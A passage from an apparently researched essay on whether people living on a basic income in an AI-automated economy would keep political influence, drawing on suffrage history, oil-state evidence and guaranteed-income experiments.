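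The surveys also date from years when most working-age Americans had jobs. If Gilens and Page are right, these people had little say over federal policy even though employers needed them, which is a problem for link 2. They also had the vote, so the finding does not help defenders of institutions either. It suggests that ordinary Americans had less influence to lose than either side assumes. If the critics of Gilens and Page are right, votes may have more influence than the two thought, but the data cannot show whether that would still be true if most people had no jobs.

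More recent evidence concerns AI directly. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. With the help of a language model, they found the speeches about AI and work and sorted the responses that politicians proposed:

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | support for firms, infrastructure |
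| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | a say for workers, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Basic income is only one item in the smallest category, and speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1 percent of all speeches in 2026. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly present AI as an opportunity. The radical left is the most likely to call for restrictions, and the little discussion of compensation comes almost entirely from the left.

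Chueri and Törnberg found radical right parties siding with the mainstream right in favour of adopting AI. This is surprising because research has repeatedly found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. People can therefore vote out of economic fear and still elect politicians who do nothing about it, perhaps because the same parties offer them something else, such as lower immigration.

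The study measures what politicians talk about, not what voters want or what parliaments enact. Earlier research that Chueri and Törnberg cite found that workers facing automation tend to support compensation, which suggests a gap between these workers and their representatives. The gap may only reflect timing, because AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work and politicians rarely spend time on problems that few constituents have. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, so a party that called for protection in opposition might support it less once in office.

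## Whether labour won people their political rights

Link 2 of the argument is that ordinary people had influence because governments and firms needed them. The history of the vote is a good test of this, because historians know when each country extended the vote and to whom. If poor people got the vote because they were useful, people whom nobody needs have reason to worry. If poor people got it some other way, or were useful for centuries without getting it, link 2 is weaker.

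### Why elites shared the vote

In 1831 about 12 percent of British men could vote. Reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 raised the share to 17, 33 and 55 percent, and the remaining men got the vote in 1918. Each reform gave the vote to people poorer than the existing voters, so the existing voters had good reason to expect higher taxes. Lord Elcho, an opponent of the 1867 reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

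*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave up power because they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and Britain had just had two decades of riots. In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. It passed one in 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park. Sweden's upper classes accepted full democracy in late 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and during workers' protests at home.

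Fear of revolt alone doesn't explain why elites extended the vote, since occasional payments would have cost them less. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which Goldstein and Salib borrow, explains it as a commitment problem, in which elites could not credibly promise to keep paying once the threat had passed.

In a much simplified example, an elite receives 40 percent of a country's income and the poor receive 60 percent. A revolt would permanently destroy 30 percent of output and give the poor the remaining 70. The elite can prevent it by paying the poor 10 percent of output. The payment is h − m, where h is the elite's share and m is the share that a revolt destroys.

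This assumes that the poor could revolt in any year. Acemoglu and Robinson assume instead that the opportunity comes and goes, for example with wars and slumps, and that the elite stops paying when it feels safe. The payment in a dangerous year, when the poor could revolt, then has to make up for the safe years, when they get nothing extra. Suppose people value next year's income 10 percent less than this year's, and let q be the chance that any later year is dangerous. The payment needed in a dangerous year is (h − m) / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

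| How often the poor could revolt | Payment needed in a dangerous year |
|---|---|
| Every year | 10% of output |
| One year in two | 18% |
| One year in five | 36% |
| One year in ten | 53% |

The elite receives only 40 percent of output, so if dangerous years come less often than about one year in six, no payment is large enough to prevent a revolt, and only giving people the vote will.

One odd consequence is that a well-organised working class may get money instead of votes. If workers can threaten the elite almost every year, they can believe its promises to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s but no real democracy until 1919. In *Conquered or Granted?*, discussed below, Przeworski objects that most German men could already vote before 1919, so the theory has to dismiss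 their votes as ineffective. He also notes that Bismarck's programmes redistributed very little.

The table also suggests that if mass unemployment frightened a government only once, the payment needed would be a full year's output. People with only one such chance would do better to demand something the government cannot easily take back. But most of them would already have the vote, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume nobody can withdraw. They defend this simplification on the grounds that excluding people from politics is hard once parties have formed.

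Taking the vote back was easier in France. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. The model therefore explains well how people without votes might get them, but it cannot predict whether they would keep them after the threat had gone.

### When revolt stops working

Automation could raise both numbers in the illustration. If machines did most of the work, the elite's share of income might rise from 40 to 90 percent. Automated production and policing might raise the share that a revolt destroys, because rebels would suffer more and owners might be able to lock captured machines remotely.

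| | Elite's share of income (h) | Share a revolt destroys (m) | Payment that prevents revolt | What the poor have in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Automation makes income less equal | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Automation also makes revolt hopeless | 90% | 95% | 0 | 10% |

In the second row the poor earn almost nothing but still end up with 70 percent of output, because a revolt would get them that much. Inequality alone therefore increases the pressure to share. The argument about a basic income holds only if revolts and strikes also become ineffective, as in the third row. Even then the poor need not live in poverty, since a tenth of an economy that had grown tenfold would be more than 70 percent of the original one.

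Elites can also respond with force, which makes the second row less reassuring. Suppose that suppressing a revolt costs 20 percent of output. Before automation, sharing costs the elite 10 percent, so it shares. After automation raises its income to 90 percent of output, sharing costs 60 percent and repression is cheaper. Haggard and Kaufman point out in *Inequality and Regime Change* that greater inequality gives elites more to fear from democracy and so more reason to repress. They report that studies of the link between inequality and type of government have had mixed results, as one would expect if inequality increases both the pressure for democracy and elite resistance to it.

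Automation might also make revolt more attractive. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that skills and knowledge are harder for rebels to seize than machines or land. A factory that depends on its engineers is worth little to rebels who have driven them out, but a fully automated one might run for whoever held the passwords. If a revolt destroyed only 10 percent of output, the elite in the second row would have to hand over 80 percent. The outcome depends on who could control captured machines, and therefore on software design as much as politics.

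Revolts also need people to act together and at the right time. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) combines Acemoglu and Robinson's theory with research on how people get used to losses. In Ova's model, a sharp fall in living standards makes revolt possible for roughly four to nine years, after which people have adjusted to being poorer. People also have to know that others are as angry as they are. They can learn this from a crowded square or a single national broadcaster, but Ova argues that they cannot learn it from personalised news feeds, because nobody knows what anyone else is seeing. The evidence on this is mixed. Social media increased protest in Russia, as Ova acknowledges, and protesters brought down governments in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024.

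### Riots and strikes

The history of a few countries can't rule out coincidence. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory that the threat of revolution led to reform, using Europe between 1820 and 1938. A country's own riots are a poor measure of that threat, since the same political crisis might cause both the riots and the reform. They used revolutions in other countries instead, because a king in Copenhagen could learn about his own danger from an uprising in Paris that he had not caused. Denmark's king promised reform in March 1848, as revolution spread across Europe and a crowd gathered outside his palace.

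In the version they published in 2014, one more revolution abroad increased the odds that a western European country would extend the vote that year by 75 percent. The share of people with the vote rose by almost 2 percentage points at first and by about 30 in the long run. Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones, and the result holds when the data stop in 1913, before the First World War.

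Aidt and Jensen also considered whether liberal ideas caused both the revolutions and the reforms. They counted the liberal writers from each country, such as Victor Hugo and John Stuart Mill, and found that the number had no clear effect on voting rights. Revolutions abroad led to smaller extensions of the vote where income was more unequal, as one would expect if elites in more unequal countries preferred repression.

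All this is good evidence that elites extended the vote partly out of fear, but much weaker evidence on whether they needed people's labour. Crowds can frighten rulers whether or not the people in them have jobs, and unemployed people have often joined such crowds. If fear was the main reason elites extended the vote, people living on a UBI might keep some leverage as long as governments remained afraid of crowds.

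Strikes are a more direct test. Aidt and Jensen review a 2007 study by Kim, which found that strikes went together with voting reforms in 12 western European countries from 1880 to the Second World War. They point out that the study did not control for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them at once, so the link may not be causal. Individual cases can be more convincing. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected votes for all men. Workers called a general strike, and within a week parliament granted all men the vote, with extra votes for those with property or education. A second general strike in 1902, for equal votes, failed after soldiers fired on demonstrators. Belgian men got equal votes in 1919, after the First World War.

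The sociologist Adaner Usmani makes the strongest case that labour mattered. His *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019) summarises a statistical study of dozens of countries over much of the modern period. He rejects Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the poor get their leverage from the threat of sudden rebellion. Rich people can each hurt an economy by not investing, but workers can do so only together. Usmani argues that economic development sometimes puts many workers in large workplaces, or in industries that the rest of the economy cannot do without.

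He measures this power by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. The quality of a country's democracy rises with this share, other things being equal. The other consistent influence he finds is the strength of large landowners, who resisted democracy. Similarly, among movements that opposed governments between 1900 and 2006, those dominated by industrial workers were more likely than others to end in democracy. The evidence for middle-class movements is mixed.

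Usmani's measure counts jobs, not strikes, so it might also capture other things that come with industry, such as cities and newspapers. It has also fallen a long way since the industries it covers were at their height. Manufacturing employed about a quarter of American workers in 1970 and employs less than a tenth now. No rich country has taken the vote away from its workers in that time, so his theory explains how people won their rights better than why they still have them. Usmani does suspect, though, that the loss of disruptive power has harmed democracy in less obvious ways.

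### Reform without a threat

Some historians and economists doubt that fear of the poor was necessary for elites to extend the vote. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico argued that British elites had a selfish reason to want more voters. When few people could vote, politicians won by handing out jobs and favours. A larger electorate would push them towards providing public goods, as selectorate theory also predicts. Members of the elite who received few favours would have gained from the change, and in the model a majority of the elite votes for it without any threat from the poor.

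If Lizzeri and Persico are right, ordinary people did not need leverage to get the vote, and perhaps would not need leverage to keep it. But their theory relies on the elite wanting what the public wants. Victorian property owners breathed the same city air as their workers and could catch cholera from the same water, whereas the owners of an automated economy might find it easier to live apart from the public.

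Party rivalry is another possible cause. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped to defeat a milder Liberal reform, then passed their own in 1867, possibly to win new votes. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, which was predictable because the reform added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control the details.

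Political rivalry is a better explanation for women's suffrage. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that 44 percent of the countries that gave women the vote did so gradually, after some men already had it. In these countries, politicians in competitive elections tended to support reform if they expected women to vote for their party. Acemoglu and Robinson do not apply their theory to women and attribute British women's suffrage mainly to changing values, though suffragettes had cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations.

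In Britain, the 1918 law gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test or whose husbands did. Most of the women who had worked in munitions factories during the First World War were too young to qualify. This weakens the popular explanation that British women won the vote through their war work, which would support link 2.

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) is the widest survey, covering the entire world since the first representative institutions. He concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it, and that the parties competing for their support then extended it to women to improve their own electoral chances. Different groups may have gained the vote in different ways, but women, half the population, gained it mostly without strikes or revolution. This matters because a group without economic leverage can gain rights when politicians expect its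 support, and people living on a UBI would be the largest group of voters.

### Soldiers and taxpayers

Some early voting laws stated what people had to contribute. France's constitution of 1795 required voters either to pay a direct tax or to have fought in at least one military campaign. Working for a master did not count as a contribution, and domestic servants were excluded.

The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that governments gave people the vote so that they would fight in wars. Przeworski tested this by comparing reforms with army size in the same year and army growth in the following year, and he reports that neither "ever matters". Aidt and Jensen's results were mixed. With one method, being at war raised the share of people with the vote by 3 to 4 percentage points, but with the other, which looks at the timing of reforms, it made no clear difference.

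Britain's law of 1918 supports the military account better than these averages do. It lowered the voting age from 21 to 19 for men who had served in the war, and it took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. Parliament was evidently thinking about who had fought. But the war had killed, exhausted and armed millions of people across Europe and brought down three empires, so it is hard to tell whether lawmakers extended the vote out of gratitude to soldiers or fear of them.

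Soldiers are a useful precedent for workers because rich democracies have since stopped needing mass armies. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973, two years after lowering the voting age to 18. Neither country reduced the right to vote afterwards. If that right had depended on conscription, it should have weakened by now.

The history of taxes on the rich is different. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed high incomes most heavily during wars of mass conscription, because voters saw those taxes as fair compensation for other people's military service. The top rate of American income tax was 94 percent in 1944 and is 37 percent today. Many other things changed in those eighty years, but the pattern fits the weak form of link 3, in which people keep their votes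 and get less from the rich. Keeping elections would not be enough to sustain a large UBI, which would also need high taxes.

### Needed but without a vote

Being needed for their labour did not win enslaved people political rights. In 1860 nearly 4 million people were enslaved in the United States, and they grew the cotton that was the country's largest export. Their owners needed their labour so much that they fought a war to keep it.

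Black men got the right to vote after the American Civil War, and lost it while landowners still relied on their labour. Southern states brought in poll taxes and literacy tests around the end of the nineteenth century, and in Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The constitutional amendment that guaranteed their vote remained in force, but did not protect them effectively until the 1960s. This case is a problem for the view that constitutions would protect people on a UBI, and also for the view that people are safe as long as their labour is needed.

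Employers who need workers can coerce them as well as bargain with them. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, the most robust finding in research on the subject is that powerful landowners who depend on labour obstruct democracy. Usmani argues that they do so because they often used undemocratic institutions to control their workers and could not move their land elsewhere. Factory owners needed labour too, but their workers could usually leave and could organise more easily.

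Early constitutions often treated employment as a reason to deny people the vote. One in Peru gave the vote to men who had property, a profession or a useful trade, provided they were not servants or day labourers. Lawmakers assumed that such workers would vote as their masters told them. Employment gave workers leverage only when there were enough of them who were free to leave and able to act together. Link 2 is therefore true in a narrower form. Labour helped people win rights under conditions that existed in industrial countries for perhaps 150 years.

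### Speenhamland

England had an early form of guaranteed minimum income, and critics have long claimed that it left its recipients powerless. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, Berkshire magistrates met in Speenhamland and agreed a scale of support. When a standard loaf cost a shilling, a labourer was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence for his wife and for each child. If he earned less than this, the parish paid the difference. A man with a wife and two children was due 7 shillings and 6 pence. If he earned 6 shillings, the parish added 1 shilling and 6 pence, and if his employer raised his pay to 7 shillings, the parish added only 6 pence.

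The economic historian Karl Polanyi made Speenhamland famous in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that farmers cut wages because the parish would make up the difference, and that labourers lost their reason to work hard and their self-respect. He also argued that because labourers lived partly on relief, they did not see themselves as a class with common interests and so did not organise. In his account, the English working class formed only after 1834, when Parliament abolished the allowances and sent people who needed help to workhouses.

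People who cite Polanyi often leave out a condition he attached. Laws of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions, and he thought that if labourers had been free to form them, the allowances might have raised wages by supporting workers during disputes. This is close to Wright's idea of a UBI as a strike fund.

Fred Block and Margaret Somers challenged Polanyi's account in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003). They argue that he relied too much on a Royal Commission of 1834, whose members had largely made up their minds before collecting evidence and drew heavily on the opinions of clergymen and landowners. Parishes mostly used the bread scale in years of very high prices and other kinds of relief in between. Block and Somers blame the poverty of farm workers mainly on the decline of rural crafts and on falling prices after the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain returned to the gold standard. They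 also describe how Polanyi's account reached the White House in 1969, where an adviser used it against the guaranteed income that Richard Nixon was considering.

The labourers' behaviour is further evidence against the claim that they were too demoralised to act. In 1830 farm workers across southern and eastern England, where parishes had relied most on allowances, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines, which had taken over work that kept them employed through the winter. The government hanged 19 of the workers and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

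These Swing riots, named after the fictitious Captain Swing who signed the threatening letters, also affected national politics. Aidt and Franck, who argue that elites give up power only under the threat of violence, found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The labourers had little bargaining power, because there were more of them than farmers needed in winter, but they still helped to frighten voters into supporting constitutional change. They gained very little, because the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off men, and most farm workers had to wait until 1884.

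### Votes lost through poor relief

The Act also barred anyone who had received parish relief in the previous twelve months from voting in the boroughs. John Stuart Mill defended this kind of rule in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), although he wanted nearly everyone else, including women, to have the vote. He thought people who could not support themselves by their labour had no right to help themselves to other people's money, and he proposed to exclude them until they had been off relief for five years.

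The exclusion of paupers outlasted several extensions of the vote. In 1885 Parliament exempted people who had received only medical help, and in 1918 it abolished the rule in the same Act that rewarded soldiers and punished conscientious objectors. Other countries kept similar rules for longer. About a dozen American states excluded paupers at some point, and Sweden barred people who depended permanently on poor relief from voting until 1945, a generation after adopting universal suffrage.

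The exclusion of people on relief from the vote in 1832 is the most direct historical support for the fear that people living on a payment could lose their political rights, because they were excluded for receiving it. It is weaker evidence that they lost the vote because nobody needed their labour, since many of them had jobs and received a top-up to their wages, and most of the others were old, ill or widowed. Voters who paid for the relief did not want its recipients to decide how much it should be.

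Parliament also paid some people from public funds without taking away their vote. The old-age pension of 1908 went to poor people over 70 who had paid no contributions, and under the Act, receiving it did not disqualify anyone from voting. Reformers wanted the pension to be a right, unlike relief, which people had to beg for. A pauper of the same age might receive a similar sum in relief but could not vote.

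A UBI would be harder to use as a reason to deny people the vote than poor relief was, because everyone would receive it and barring recipients would leave no voters. A guaranteed minimum income would be easier to use this way while most people still had jobs, because only a minority would receive it. But Mill also argued that people who pay no taxes should not vote on how to spend them. If most people lived on a public payment, a rule that only net taxpayers could vote would leave elections to the owners of the machines, and the rule would not have to mention the payment.

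## What oil states show

Some governments already need very little tax from their people because oil pays for most of what they do. These governments are the closest parallel to a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, and Drago and Laine modeled their idea of an "intelligence curse" on them.

Political scientists call a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue, rather than on taxes, a rentier state. Hussein Mahdavy wrote the earliest modern study, mostly about Iran, in 1970, and the theory took shape in the late 1980s, after governments across the developing world had taken control of their oil. The theory holds that taxation makes rulers bargain, because people who pay taxes want a say in how the government spends the money. A ruler with oil can spend money on people without taxing their wages, so fewer people demand a say.

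### Welfare or neglect

Scholars disagree about whether such a ruler will look after the population. Rentier state theory, which grew out of studies of the Middle East, predicts that rulers will buy consent with free schools, hospitals, cheap fuel and government jobs. Researchers who model rulers' choices mathematically, including Acemoglu and Robinson, expect rulers to neglect the population. In their models, a ruler pays for schools and clinics partly because healthy, educated people produce more and so pay more tax. Oil makes that reason much weaker, while educated people remain better at organising opposition. These views are close to the two predictions about a basic income, that people will live comfortably but have no say, or that the payment will never arrive.

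*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) gives an example of each, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 a year | just over $8,000 a year |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
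| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Child mortality in Oman fell at one of the fastest rates in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil money, and the state outside the security services barely developed.

*Position*, the paper on token taxes, was wrong about abject poverty in Oman. Oman's child mortality rate, less than a third of its region's average, is too low for a country of destitute people. Eibl and Hertog use the phrase "abject poverty" about Equatorial Guinea, not Oman. *Position* also names Saudi Arabia, where press estimates from 2012 put between 2 and 4 million citizens, at most about a fifth of the total, below a poverty line of about $530 a month. The paper's claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s. The mistake matters because Saudi Arabia and Oman are evidence for the other prediction, in which people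 live fairly well and have little influence.

### Why Oman's rulers became generous

Oil money alone did little for Omanis. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found oil in the mid-1960s, hated debt and distrusted schools. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people", he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget allocated 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

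An insurgency began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and they promised people a share of the country's wealth. A second group began organising in the rest of Oman in 1969. British diplomats feared a takeover, and in July 1970 they helped Qaboos depose his father, the sultan. Within days Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Oil let Qaboos pay for these services and for heavy spending on the army, which still took 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975. He had defeated the rebels by 1976.

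Eibl and Hertog tested whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They took oil-rich countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to take over the government, and compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had no such movement but whose health and schooling had previously followed a similar path. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. There was no consistent improvement in countries without oil or where the rebels wanted a region to break away. Only left-wing movements had a clear effect, though there were few movements of other kinds, such as religious ones. Repression increased in all the groups.

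The rulers in these cases did not need more workers or taxpayers, so the study is further evidence that people can win benefits by frightening a government, as European workers did when they won the vote. However, an automated police force might remove that fear. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil states without a threat treat their people worse than other states do, so the study supports the claim that threats lead to welfare much better than the claim that oil leads to neglect.

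### Whether the benefits last

The commitment problem in link 4 is that a ruler who has bought off a revolt with benefits could withdraw them once the danger has passed. Oman's left-wing movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has gone on providing generous services ever since. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that withdrawing a programme gives opponents something to rally around. More than forty years of benefits without an organised threat is perhaps the best evidence against link 4 from the oil states.

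Rulers have been less reliable in paying benefits when money was short. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes Gulf monarchies introducing new taxes and cutting subsidies that citizens had received for generations in return for allegiance. Saudi Arabia, where citizens do not elect the national government, cut public employees' allowances in September 2016. It restored them seven months later, after people had called for protests online, although officials credited better finances. When the oil price fell again in 2020, the government ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals, about $270, and tripled its sales tax to 15 percent. It kept the higher tax after the price recovered.

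The Gulf states are also a problem for link 2. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do almost all the private-sector work. Employers need these workers badly, yet the workers cannot vote or form unions, and for decades many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Private firms need citizens' labour much less, but citizens receive free schooling and health care, and often a government job. The difference in treatment depends on citizenship rather than on how much employers need someone's labour. That should partly reassure people who trust legal rights, but a ruler can take citizenship away, as Kuwait has done to tens of thousands of people since 2024.

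### Oil and democracy

*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) examines countries that were not resource-rich before making major resource discoveries after 1950. After the discoveries, incomes and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. If Smith is right, people's welfare can improve while their political influence declines.

The modern dispute about oil and democracy began with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), in which the American political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. But oil countries might differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back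 to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, Haber and Menaldo found 8 where more resource income went with less democracy, 19 where it went with more democracy, and 26 with no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of those two centuries could show nothing. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross calculated how often countries became democratic before and after this change:

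| Oil income per person | Chance of becoming democratic each year, 1940–1980 | Chance each year, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, while a major oil producer would have a 14 percent chance. The table also shows that oil countries became more democratic on average after the 1970s but that other countries changed much more, so comparing oil countries with their own past is misleading.

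The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They also say they cannot prove that government control of the oil was the cause, because the data on nationalisation are too poor.

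Oil seems to have done its political harm once governments received the profits directly. If that was the cause, a government that owned the AI companies would resemble the oil states of the 1980s more closely than one that taxed private firms would. This is awkward for the many people who worry about the power of AI companies and would prefer public ownership. But Carvalho describes the danger that private AI companies would gain a say in what the government does.

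Later reviews support part of the original finding. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, with 246 estimates, which found that oil reduces democracy. He concludes that oil helps dictatorships survive. Studies of democracies conflict. Some find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds that the effect depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that there is still no consensus on whether the political curse exists, but also see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Income from AI would therefore probably help today's autocrats stay in power, but the oil evidence is a much weaker guide to what it would do to a democracy.

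### Democracies that found oil

For evidence about countries that were already democratic, Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. Masi and Ricciuti studied fifteen developing countries in which the rate of oil discoveries peaked in the 1970s or later, and compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had not had such a peak. India's mix, for example, was mostly Japan and Costa Rica. In the twelve countries that had a good match, democracy was on average 8 percent lower than in the comparison countries. About twenty years after its peak, Cameroon scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison mix scored 4.6.

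India and Colombia were the only two countries with high democracy scores beforehand. Both scored slightly below their comparison mixes afterwards, but chance could explain the differences. Neither country depended on oil, since natural resources brought in only about 2 percent of India's national income in the years before its peak and 7 percent of Colombia's, compared with 48 percent of Gabon's. The study is therefore weak evidence about a democracy that gets most of its money from one industry. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tighten their grip when oil becomes scarcer, to keep what is left. This explanation would not apply to AI, which does not run out.

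Norway is a better example, though it was not in their sample. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when drillers found a large field in the North Sea in 1969, and it had capable officials and little corruption. The government took a direct stake in the industry and taxed oil companies' profits at rates that reached 78 percent. It puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and now holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, currently estimated at 3 percent a year. On $300,000, that is $9,000 a year, or $750 a month. Norway spends the money on public services and pensions, while Alaska pays part of its oil income to residents in cash.

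Norway shows that voters can keep control of an enormous fortune for decades, and it is good evidence that a democracy can tax a very profitable industry heavily. Defenders of democratic institutions are right to cite it. But Norwegians kept working after the oil arrived: about three-quarters of working-age people have jobs, and the government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Because citizens kept their wages and their value as taxpayers as well as their votes, Norway's success cannot show whether votes alone would be enough in a country where nobody needs workers.

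Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, may become another test. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics as the curse would suggest. In October 2024 the government promised a one-off cash payment to each household, then changed it to about $480 for each adult after public complaints. An election was less than a year away, and voters evidently had some influence over the terms. But Guyana has not produced oil for long enough to show much, and its employers are short of workers.

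Venezuela is the strongest case against relying on elections. It became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a large oil producer, and stayed one for four decades. Its elected governments used oil money to pay for welfare. When the oil price fell in the 1980s, living standards fell too, and voters eventually turned to Hugo Chávez, who was elected in 1998. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, brought the courts and the electoral authority under their control. Venezuela shows how much can go wrong when voters depend on a single source of money that then shrinks, but it was a poorer and more corrupt democracy than Norway, so a rich one wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

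### Where the comparison fails

Drago and Laine's two reasons for expecting AI to be worse than oil both hold up. Oil does not replace teachers, nurses or builders, so their labour keeps its value even where few people work in the oilfields. Oil could also run out or lose its buyers, which gives rulers a reason to prepare for a time when they will need their people. A state with a permanent income from AI would not have even that reason to change. The Saudi government wants an economy that depends less on oil, and about a third of Saudi women are now in the labour force, roughly twice the share of a decade ago. The government let women drive in 2018, but that year it also imprisoned some of the women who had campaigned for it. Being needed brought Saudi women more freedom in daily life, but not influence over the government.

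Other differences make AI less threatening. The largest AI companies are mostly in the United States, an established democracy, and governments can tax them by law. But taxing them may be harder than taxing oil, because a company can shift its profits to a country with lower taxes and nobody can move an oilfield. *Position* proposes avoiding this problem by taxing AI where people use it, not where the company is based.

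Most Gulf citizens have also never had a vote that could remove their government. They had so little influence to lose that their case cannot show that people lose influence when the state stops needing their taxes. For citizens of a democracy to lose theirs, somebody would have to take away their vote or make it ineffective. Kuwait is a partial exception, because its citizens had elected a parliament since 1963, and members used it to protect public benefits and block new taxes. In May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. But Kuwait's emirs had always chosen the prime minister, so voters there could never dismiss the people who control the money, as Norwegian voters can.

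## Whether recipients take less part in politics

To test whether voters in a democracy lose interest in politics when they receive money they did not earn, researchers have followed people who received regular payments and checked whether they voted. This is a more direct test than the example of the oil states, which cannot answer the question.

The results bear on link 3, the claim that voting does not make up for losing the influence people have when others need them. If people living on a payment stopped voting, elections would protect them even less than the argument assumes. In *Beyond SES* (1995), Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman argued that people take part in politics when they have the money, time and practical skills for it, so a payment should make poor people more active. Rentier state theory and Acemoglu's comparison of UBI with bread and circuses imply that it would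 make them less active.

In most Western democracies, richer people vote more than poorer people. The two groups also differ in education, age and health, so this gap cannot show whether receiving money affects voting. *The Effect of Income on Turnout*, a preprint that uses public employees' salary records, notes that recent studies of people who received a windfall found no change in their voting.

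### A gift of $1,000 a month

The most thorough American test took place in Texas and Illinois. For three years, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. OpenResearch, a research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the study. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024).

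The researchers checked official records of registration and voting, and surveyed participants about their other political activity. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on either. It also rules out an effect as large as the usual difference in turnout between richer and poorer Americans would suggest. For example, if people with an extra $12,000 a year were normally 6 points more likely to vote, and the money itself were the reason, the researchers would have seen turnout about 6 points higher among recipients than in the comparison group.

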